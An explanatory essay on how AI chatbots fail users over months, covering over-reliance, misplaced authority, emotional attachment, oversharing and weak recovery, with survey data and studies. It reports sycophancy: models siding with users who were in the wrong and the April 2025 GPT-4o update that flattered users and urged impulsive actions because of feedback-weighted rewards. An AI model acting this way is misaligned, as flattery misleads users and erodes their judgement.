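# How AI products fail their users over time: over-reliance, misplaced authority, emotional attachment and weak recovery

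## What is a behavioural failure of an AI product?

Behavioural failures of AI products are harms that develop from how people use a product over weeks or months. They can occur even when most of the product's answers are correct. These products are chatbots and related tools that run on large language models, programs that generate text in response to what a user types or says. Users may accept wrong answers, treat the product as an expert, become harmfully attached to it, tell it too much, or be unable to recover after a mistake.

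Nadia, an invented user, manages rented flats for a small letting agency. In January she starts using a chatbot to draft letters to tenants, and she checks every date and sum against the file. The drafts are nearly always right, and by March she only skims the first paragraph before pressing send. In April, after a separation, she begins asking it in the evenings about her marriage, then about her medication and her debts. She finds this easier than talking to her sister, and stops ringing her. In May she asks how much notice the agency must give to end a particular tenancy. The chatbot gives the wrong figure for that kind of tenancy, with a paragraph of legal-sounding reasons, and she accepts it as she would a solicitor's advice.

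In June the tenant disputes the notice. Nadia returns to the same conversation, where the chatbot apologises and gives a second figure, also wrong, and then a third. She threw out her old checklist in the spring, no colleague has followed the case, and the product's help page lists no way to contact a person.

### The five patterns

Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, or depending on the system so much that one's own judgement or ability suffers. Nadia does both. Experimenters mostly measure the first, as the share of wrong outputs that users accept.

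Misplaced authority means treating an AI's output as expert judgement when its record, knowledge of the case or accountability does not justify doing so. A solicitor would have asked what kind of tenancy it was, and would have had to answer for the mistake. Misplaced authority overlaps with over-reliance, but one can occur without the other. For example, a user in a hurry may accept a wrong sum without thinking the chatbot is an expert.

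Emotional attachment is a bond that a user feels with an AI product, and it may be harmless or even helpful. It becomes a failure when it turns into emotional over-reliance, where seeking support from the AI is compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. In Nadia's case, the lost calls to her sister are a stronger sign of this than the evening chats.

A user overshares when they tell an AI product more than they would if they knew who could read, keep or sell the information. Someone who understands the privacy terms and still describes their debts is not oversharing, because they are taking the risk knowingly.

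Weak recovery has no settled definition in the research literature. Here it means failing to return to a correct or safe course after something has gone wrong. The failure can lie with the model, the product or the user, or with all three at once, as in Nadia's case in June.

One pattern can lead to another. A user who has stopped checking the product's work finds an error late, after it has gone out in a letter, and by then may lack the skill to fix it. A user who is attached to a product tends to tell it more about herself, so its replies suit her better and she finds it harder to leave after it makes a mistake. A user who finds the chatbot wise about her marriage may also trust it on tenancy law, where it hasn't shown that it is reliable.

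This chain is plausible, but it may not describe most users. Carrigan's *Regular Claude users are slightly less likely to have personal conversations* describes an argument from his forthcoming book that people who ask a chatbot to do tasks tend to start talking to it about personal things, because the tasks get them into the habit of telling it what is going on. However, he also quotes contrary figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. According to Anthropic, people who had used Claude for six months or more had 10% fewer personal conversations than newer users. The difference is small, and the comparison does not follow the same people over time. Early adopters may simply have used Claude for work from the start.

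### How the products work

Developers build a chatbot in stages. First they train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The result can continue a passage but is a poor answerer of questions. Next they collect ratings. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* chosen to reproduce those picks:

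probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. Finally, developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Many developers now also use ratings from other AI models, and automatic checks for answers that are plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code.

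The score reflects what raters preferred, which is close to what is good for a user but not identical. A rater who reads a stranger's account of a quarrel gets only one side and may well prefer the reply that takes that side. If enough raters do this, training rewards agreement for its own sake. Developers call the result sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A rater who compares two single answers also cannot see what the user will be doing three months later.

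The model itself keeps no record of a conversation. Each time the user sends a message, the product gives the model the conversation so far, up to a length limit, and the model generates the next reply from that text. A wrong figure in the fourth message is therefore still part of the input at the fortieth, which is one reason Nadia might have done better to start a new conversation. A memory feature stores facts or summaries from old conversations and adds them to the input of new ones. This saves the user from repeating herself, but it also carries forward old mistakes and things she said in confidence.

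AI products differ in what they offer to do. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, takes any kind of request, from help with a spreadsheet to support with grief. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, offers ongoing social or romantic conversation, usually with a named character that has its own personality. An agent acts on the user's behalf, so its errors may be actions it has already taken, such as sending an email. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are agents that have their own cloud computer and browser and keep working while the user is away, as the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 describes in *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026).

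The boundaries between types of AI product are loose. A user can name a Dot and choose its looks, much as in a companion app. People also have most of their personal conversations with AI in ordinary assistants. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, found that 83% of people who used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI.

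### Model, product and user

When something goes wrong, it helps to ask whether the problem is a fault in the model's output, a feature of the product, or a change in the user's behaviour. The wrong notice period and sycophancy are both faults in output. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined sycophancy in conversations where people wanted a view on what to do next. The company used a classifier, a program that labels whether a conversation shows a given pattern, to check, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and gave praise in proportion to merit. Willison (2026) quotes the finding that 9% of these conversations showed sycophantic behaviour, rising to 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These percentages describe Claude's replies and don't show whether anyone acted on them.

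Product features include memory, persona, notifications and the interface. A company can change any of these without changing the model. If Nadia's phone lights up at ten each evening with an invitation to continue the chat, the company chose to send that notification, and retraining the model would not stop it. It can be hard to tell from the outside what causes a problem. In the Elon survey, 27% of the people who used AI for personal purposes said their bot at times wants to keep them talking. That impression could come from the model's training, a company's instructions to the model, or the design of the interface.

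Changes in the user's behaviour are the hardest to see, because they may not show in any single answer. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a separate Elon poll from May 2026, found that 39% of language-model users felt they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% felt lazy or prone to easy shortcuts at least some of the time. These are self-assessments, and some people who worry about dependence will have lost nothing, while others may have lost a skill they have not yet needed.

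The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a better model might have got the notice period right, but Nadia would still be sending letters she had not read. A careful user can also get a faulty answer and come to no harm.

Reliance, deference and attachment are therefore not failures in themselves. Suppose a check costs *c* and would reliably catch an error that has probability *p* and would cost *L*. The check is worth making when *p* × *L* exceeds *c*. With a 1% chance of error, a letter about bin collection that could cause £5 of trouble carries an expected loss of 5 pence, which doesn't justify ten minutes of checking. With the same chance of error, a notice that could cost the agency £4,000 carries an expected loss of £40. Nadia's mistake was to treat the two alike. Deferring to a better-informed source is sensible for the same reason, provided the source is also better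 informed about the case in hand.

Attachment can also have benefits. In the Elon survey, 77% of people who used AI for personal purposes said they often or sometimes felt better after an interaction, while 16% said they felt worse. Only 11% would generally rather talk to AI than to friends or family. The sample excludes anyone who stopped using AI more than six months earlier after a bad experience, so these figures probably make the effects look somewhat better than they are.

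### How many people use these products, and for what

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September. By early December ChatGPT had passed that number, with more than 100 million paying users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The count may exceed the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 usage study, which counted signed-in users by login and everyone else by browser cookie, so a person who had two accounts or cleared their cookies could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

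Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week. In February 2026, 49% of US adults told the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, that they used chatbots, The Next Web reports. Children also use chatbots, and most turn to them for homework and when stressed, lonely or anxious, according to Chatterjee (2026) in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*.

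Estimates of personal and emotional use vary far more. The Elon survey, whose questions Washington Post staff helped to write, screened members of an online panel run by the polling firm YouGov (Rainie and Husser, 2026, methods document for *The Rise of AI Companions*). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives Pew's result. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports a much higher estimate from a survey for George Mason University.

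*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026), published in November on the medical news site Healio, reports on a journal study. The headline does not mention that all the participants were Israeli, which appears in NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью. Израильское исследование* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
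|---|---|---|---|
| Rainie and Husser, May 2026 | 4,031 US adults who use the internet | Any of seven uses in the past six months, including entertainment | 27% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Use of chatbots for emotional support | 10% |
| Open Minds, December 2025 | 507 US adults | Use of chatbots for stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 53.6% |
| NEWSru.co.il, November 2025 | 584 Israeli adults who had used generative AI in the past year | Ever asking AI for emotional support, coping advice or mental health help | 29.3% |

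Much of the spread comes from what each survey counted. Elon's survey classed 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users", but using AI for entertainment was enough to qualify, and two-thirds of the group had done so. Only 32% of the group had discussed their feelings with AI, and 20% had turned to it when lonely, which is about 9% and 5% of internet-using adults. Those shares are close to Pew's figures of 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship.

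Everyone in the Israeli study already used AI, while Pew's 10% is a share of all adults. Pew's figure works out to about 20% of chatbot users, which closes roughly half the gap between the two studies. The Israeli study counted people who had had only one such conversation, and its question covered coping advice as well as support. Among its participants in severe psychological distress, the share was 47%. The study did not assess whether the chats helped or harmed them.

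The George Mason figure is harder to reconcile because it is larger than the share of adults who used chatbots at all in Pew's survey two months later. With 507 respondents, chance explains an error of only about four points, so the sample probably had a higher proportion of chatbot users than the public does. Pew draws on a panel of randomly selected adults, as Becker's Behavioral Health notes in *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), so its 10% is the safer estimate for American adults as a whole. The rate is twice as high among adults under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

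Company logs yield even smaller numbers because they count conversations rather than users. Anthropic found that users sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations. A survey would count someone who has forty-nine chats about work and one about a divorce as a personal user, but only 2% of her logged conversations would be personal.

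## Why do accuracy and satisfaction scores miss these failures?

Developers mostly judge a chatbot by how often its answers are right, how users rate them and how often users come back. Between January and May, Nadia's chatbot would have done well on all three. Its drafts were nearly always right, she liked them, and she started using it in the evenings as well as at work. None of these measures shows whether she read the letters before sending them.

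### The over-reliance rate

Experimenters get closer to the problem by counting what users do with wrong answers. They calculate an over-reliance rate and its counterpart for right answers, the under-reliance rate:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Suppose a user gets 1,000 outputs a month, 900 of them right. In month one she checks most of them, and accepts 810 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. By month six she has mostly stopped checking, and accepts 890 right ones and 90 wrong ones. The last column of the table shows the result if the developer then raises the model's accuracy to 95% and she still rarely checks.

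| | Month one | Month six | Month-six habit, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Right outputs accepted | 810 of 900 | 890 of 900 | about 939 of 950 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 45 of 50 |
| Over-reliance rate | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Accuracy is the same in months one and six, but the user acts on three times as many errors. The better model halves that number to 45, which is still half as many again as in month one. In general:

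errors acted on = outputs × (1 − accuracy) × over-reliance rate

At an over-reliance rate of 90%, accuracy would have to reach about 96.7% to bring the errors back down to 30. A company that tracked only how often users accept an output would see the acceptance rate rise from 84% to 98%, and might well interpret that as growing satisfaction.

The user isn't necessarily worse off in month six. She rejected 160 outputs in month one, 90 of which were fine, and only 20 in month six. If she redoes every rejected output correctly, she has 140 fewer to redo in month six but lets through 60 more errors. Ignoring the time she spends checking, this leaves her worse off if an error is more than about 2.3 times as bad as having to redo an output. A clumsy sentence in a letter about bins is probably less serious than that, but an invalid notice is far more serious.

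A low over-reliance rate means little by itself, because a user who rejects everything scores zero. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that any test of how well people use AI must score catching errors together with leaving correct output alone. Accepting a wrong answer can still do more harm than rejecting a correct one. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and supervisors, but one who accepts a wrong answer may give the wrong dose.

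Researchers calculate the rates in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decision, which doesn't show whether a person was right because of the AI or in spite of it. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. In 20 of the 22, participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses this design and looks only at cases where the user at first disagreed with the AI, so over-reliance there means switching to a wrong answer. This method isolates the AI's influence, but it leaves out people like Nadia, who don't form their own view before reading the draft.

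A failure rate also depends on its denominator. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) tested teams that answered questions with AI help, and found that the AI misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right. That is a share of right first answers, so it isn't comparable to a share of wrong outputs. The figure rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

Two gaps remain. Raees and Papangelis note that few experimenters have followed how a person's reliance develops over time, which is what the six-month example is meant to show. Calculating the rate also requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Experimenters have an answer key, but a company with a billion users usually does not.

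### When the model knows the answer and the user doesn't get it

Users can also get no benefit from a model's high accuracy. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, provides the clearest evidence. It asked 1,298 adults in the UK to work out what might be wrong with an imagined patient and what to do about it. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache during an evening out, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

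The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home except a language model, and most searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions, where the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one.

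The transcripts show roughly where accuracy fell. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases, averaged across the three. So accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points before the model mentioned a relevant condition, and by at least 34 more between that point and the participant's final answer.

Incomplete information accounts for much of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the information needed, where a doctor would have asked for the rest. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

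The second loss occurs when participants choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than picking at random from what the model had mentioned. Some participants accepted wrong suggestions and others dropped correct ones, so the result reflects both over-reliance and under-reliance.

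The usual substitutes for human testing, benchmark questions and simulated users, would not have revealed these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on multiple-choice medical questions matched to scenarios where people using the models scored below 20%. When language models played the patients in place of the human participants, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

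The participants were paid £2.25 to read about somebody else's headache, and a person in real pain might be more or less careful. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, but they still have to find out what is wrong with the user. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, August 2026) tested three newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted patients whose first messages were vague, for example that a leg was sore and they had maybe pulled it. In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. One patient thought he had food poisoning but was a diabetic who had skipped his insulin. None of the three models' first replies asked him about long-term illness or regular medicines.

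The models corrected a dangerous plan eight of the nine times a patient mentioned one, so an evaluator who graded only the end of the conversation would have been fairly satisfied. A real patient might have left the chat before the correction. When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask about urgent matters first, early home-care advice fell to 0 of 12. The test used only four invented cases, with one run of each, so it shows that the problem persists in newer models but not how common it is.

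A test's format can also exaggerate failures. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that exam-style prompts cause some of the errors researchers have recorded in health chatbots.

The gap is smaller outside medicine. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had paid volunteers answer questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from either GPT-4o or a much weaker model. GPT-4o beat the weaker model by 25 percentage points when the models worked alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them. Users asked less complete questions than a benchmark does, which reduced GPT-4o's advantage, and they caught some of the weaker model's mistakes. On the mathematics questions, people with GPT-4o still did considerably better than people without help. A buyer comparing the two products by benchmark score would have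 identified the better one but overestimated how much the difference mattered.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike answers to a medical scenario, advice about a quarrel or a business idea usually can't be checked against an answer key, so developers rely more on whether users like the reply. That reliance led OpenAI to release a version of ChatGPT in April 2025 that it withdrew within days.

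OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that the weight of each signal shapes the result. The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

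A small calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Let *w* be the weight on user feedback:

total reward = (1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × feedback score

Suppose a candid reply has a main score of 0.8 and a feedback score of 0.5, because some users dislike hearing that they are wrong. A flattering reply has a main score of 0.6 and a feedback score of 0.9. If feedback makes up a tenth of the combined score (*w* = 0.1), the candid reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63, and training moves the model towards candour. If *w* is above one third, the flattering reply scores higher (0.75 to 0.65 at *w* = 0.5), and training moves the model towards flattery even if nobody intended it.

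Before release, OpenAI checked the new version with test questions, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and an A/B test, which compared the behaviour of a small number of users given the new version with that of other users. The test questions gave good results, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

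The A/B test also went well. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in *The New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users preferred the replies of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI. Flattery raises both preference and return rates, so the test could not distinguish a better assistant from a more flattering one.

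Only the hands-on testers had doubts, and accounts of what they reported differ. According to OpenAI, some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, and had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, managers had a specific warning. On either account, managers gave more weight to the A/B test. Willison (2025) considered this OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode.

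OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Complaints came at once. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More worryingly, OpenAI itself reported that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model as a temporary fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

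The previous version had the same fault to a lesser degree. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a March update called GG, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. The company kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. A less validating default model, GPT-5, did not arrive until August. The public outcry got rid of the flattery that people found ridiculous, but a milder form, which users are much worse at noticing, stayed in use for months.

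In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The fuller explanation a few days later set out changes to the release process:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even when A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the checks before release.
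- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision, and some versions go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

The first of these is the most important, because it lets people overrule a metric with their own judgement. Measuring long-term satisfaction is a weaker safeguard. It would detect flattery that users tire of, but someone who depends on a product may be satisfied with it for years. The commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

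OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen a year before, though public posts showed emotional use rising earlier.

### How people judge advice that flatters them

The update showed that users can prefer a sycophantic model, but not how its advice affects them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested those effects in experiments published in *Science*.

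The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. Across requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the writer is 0% by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. Reddit users can misjudge a conflict, but the team got similar results with other raters.

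The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as commercial products did.

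| Effect of sycophantic replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined conflicts | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make repairs | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

The effects are smaller in the more realistic experiment, where participants knew the whole story and had presumably already made up their minds about some of it. A 10% drop in willingness to repair things is about half a point on the seven-point scale. In their messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

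Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were about 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. Many called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair", and those who thought their model was more objective were also more strongly affected by it. In conversation logs from outside the laboratory, users also gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering exchanges.

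Warning labels would probably not help much. Cheng and colleagues told some readers that a reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it changed their judgement just as much. A neutral, machine-like tone didn't alter the effect on judgement either. One likely reason sycophantic replies had this effect is that they seldom mentioned how the other person might see things.

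The experiments have limits. The researchers compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts in the live chats. Some of those participants may have been in the right, in which case the agreeable model gave them the better answer. The "dependence" in the paper's title means that participants said they intended to return after a single session. The researchers did not check whether participants later returned or apologised.

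Even so, a developer would have collected these ratings, and training on them would produce more of the replies that made people surer of themselves and less inclined to reconcile. The company's ratings and return visits would then rise, which is close to what happened with HH.

### What each measure can and cannot pick up

| Measure | Can reveal | Can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test questions | Wrong answers to complete, clearly worded questions | Errors that users accept, facts they leave out, and flattery where there is no agreed answer |
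| User ratings | Mistakes and mannerisms that users notice | Mistakes they miss and agreement they enjoy |
| Engagement, such as return visits and time spent | A product that people are abandoning | Whether people come back because it is useful, out of habit or because they are attached |

Misplaced authority tends to raise ratings, because a confident answer seems good until it fails. By then the user may have forgotten the conversation or stopped using the product, and few people go back to change an old rating. Accuracy tests don't detect oversharing. It may even improve the other two measures, since a model with more information about a user can give replies that suit her better.

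Engagement is especially misleading when something has gone wrong. When Nadia went back in June to get the notice period corrected, a company that counted messages would have recorded an active user having a longer conversation than usual.

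## How does over-reliance grow with use?

The user in the last section's worked example accepted 30% of wrong outputs in month one and 90% in month six. She could have reached 90% without becoming careless, by adjusting sensibly to what she saw, because she couldn't take into account the errors she missed.

### Why a sensible user stops checking

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and an error that gets through takes 500 minutes to fix. Under the earlier rule, a check should take less time than it can be expected to save, so checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of an error is above 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4%.

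The user doesn't know the true chance, so she has to estimate it from experience. Laplace's rule, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a limited record, gives:

estimated error rate = (errors noticed + 1) ÷ (outputs so far + 2)

If she has noticed no errors, the estimate after *n* outputs is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). It starts at 50% and falls to about 8% after ten outputs, 1% after a hundred and 0.4% after 248. Beyond that point checking no longer seems worthwhile, so she stops checking. At ten drafts a day, she gets there in about five working weeks.

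Her reasoning is fairly safe if her checks catch every error. With a true error rate of 1%, she would have only about an 8% chance of finding no mistakes in 248 outputs. But she counts any error she misses as a correct output. If her checks catch only half the errors, her chance of finding no mistakes rises to about 29%.

Her estimate of the error rate gets worse once she stops checking, because she keeps counting unchecked outputs as correct. After 1,000 outputs with no error noticed, the estimate is 0.1%. If the true rate is 1%, she has by then missed seven or eight errors since she stopped checking, and she will learn of them only if somebody complains, as Nadia's tenant did. One complaint would raise the estimate only to 0.2%, and she would need to notice four errors before checking seemed worthwhile again. She could avoid this by counting only the outputs she had checked, but few people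 keep such records.

She may also apply the estimate to the wrong task. Nadia did this when she moved from routine letters to a tenancy law question, where the chatbot's error rate was probably higher.

Real users don't calculate like this, and many react to one embarrassing mistake much more strongly than Laplace's rule implies. Older machines produced the same general pattern, though. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that automating most of a job leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, with less practice than before. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and found that it affected experts as well as beginners, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and that simple practice did not eliminate it.

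### Accepting answers without a track record

In the model, a new user checks everything, because she initially estimates that the AI is wrong 50% of the time. Many people are much less wary. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberate reasoning.

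*Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) describes three experiments with 1,372 participants. The experiments used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had altered to give wrong answers about half the time. In one experiment, participants consulted it on about 50% of the puzzles.

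Kyle Orland of Ars Technica reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that, overall, participants accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%. Neither time pressure nor incentives eliminated cognitive surrender. Shaw and Nave found more of it among people who trusted AI more, and among those who scored lower on fluid intelligence or on "need for cognition", roughly how much a person enjoys thinking hard.

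The 73.2% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Many people get these puzzles wrong on their own, so some participants would have given a wrong answer anyway. The chatbot was also much less reliable than the ones participants were used to, and they had no obvious reason to suspect it.

The experiments were too short to show reliance growing, but they suggest that users bring confidence from other products. In the checking model, someone who arrives with the equivalent of 200 good answers from elsewhere would stop checking a new product after about 50 outputs instead of 250.

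### What experienced users do

The best evidence on how supervision changes with experience comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, such as running a command, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

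The model predicts this decline in checking. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

That is plausible for software, where a user can run the code and see whether it works. It would be harder for Nadia, who can't check a notice period by sending the notice. Anthropic also acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and some of the move to automatic approval may be people changing a default they dislike. Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of vigilance. In 32% of cases users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction,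 but in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The most experienced users may have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in mid-February must have averaged about five a day. People who disliked or distrusted the product would rarely have reached that many sessions.

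The study did not measure how many bad actions users let through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that did. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, an over-reliance rate of about 86%. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

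The drop came much sooner than the 250 outputs in the worked example. One reason may be that the testers were working in an artificial environment and not on their own code, so an error would have done them almost no harm and even a quick check may not have seemed worthwhile. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was arguing for an automated check to replace step-by-step approval.

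In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate is partly justified. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. They evidently scrutinise Claude's work when they have a real choice, which supports the view that they supervise differently rather than less. However, reviewing a plan won't catch a dangerous command that the plan doesn't mention.

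### Can existing skill fade?

The worked example has so far assumed that a check always takes 2 minutes. If users lose skill, a check takes longer or catches less. At 10 minutes a check, the user in the example would stop checking once her estimate fell to 2%, after only 48 outputs. Less checking could then mean less practice, which would make checking even slower.

The most direct evidence that experienced professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI used there marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen and is not a language model. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced the system at the end of 2021. The system was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations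 from the three months before its arrival with unaided examinations from the three months after.

Budzyń and colleagues measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

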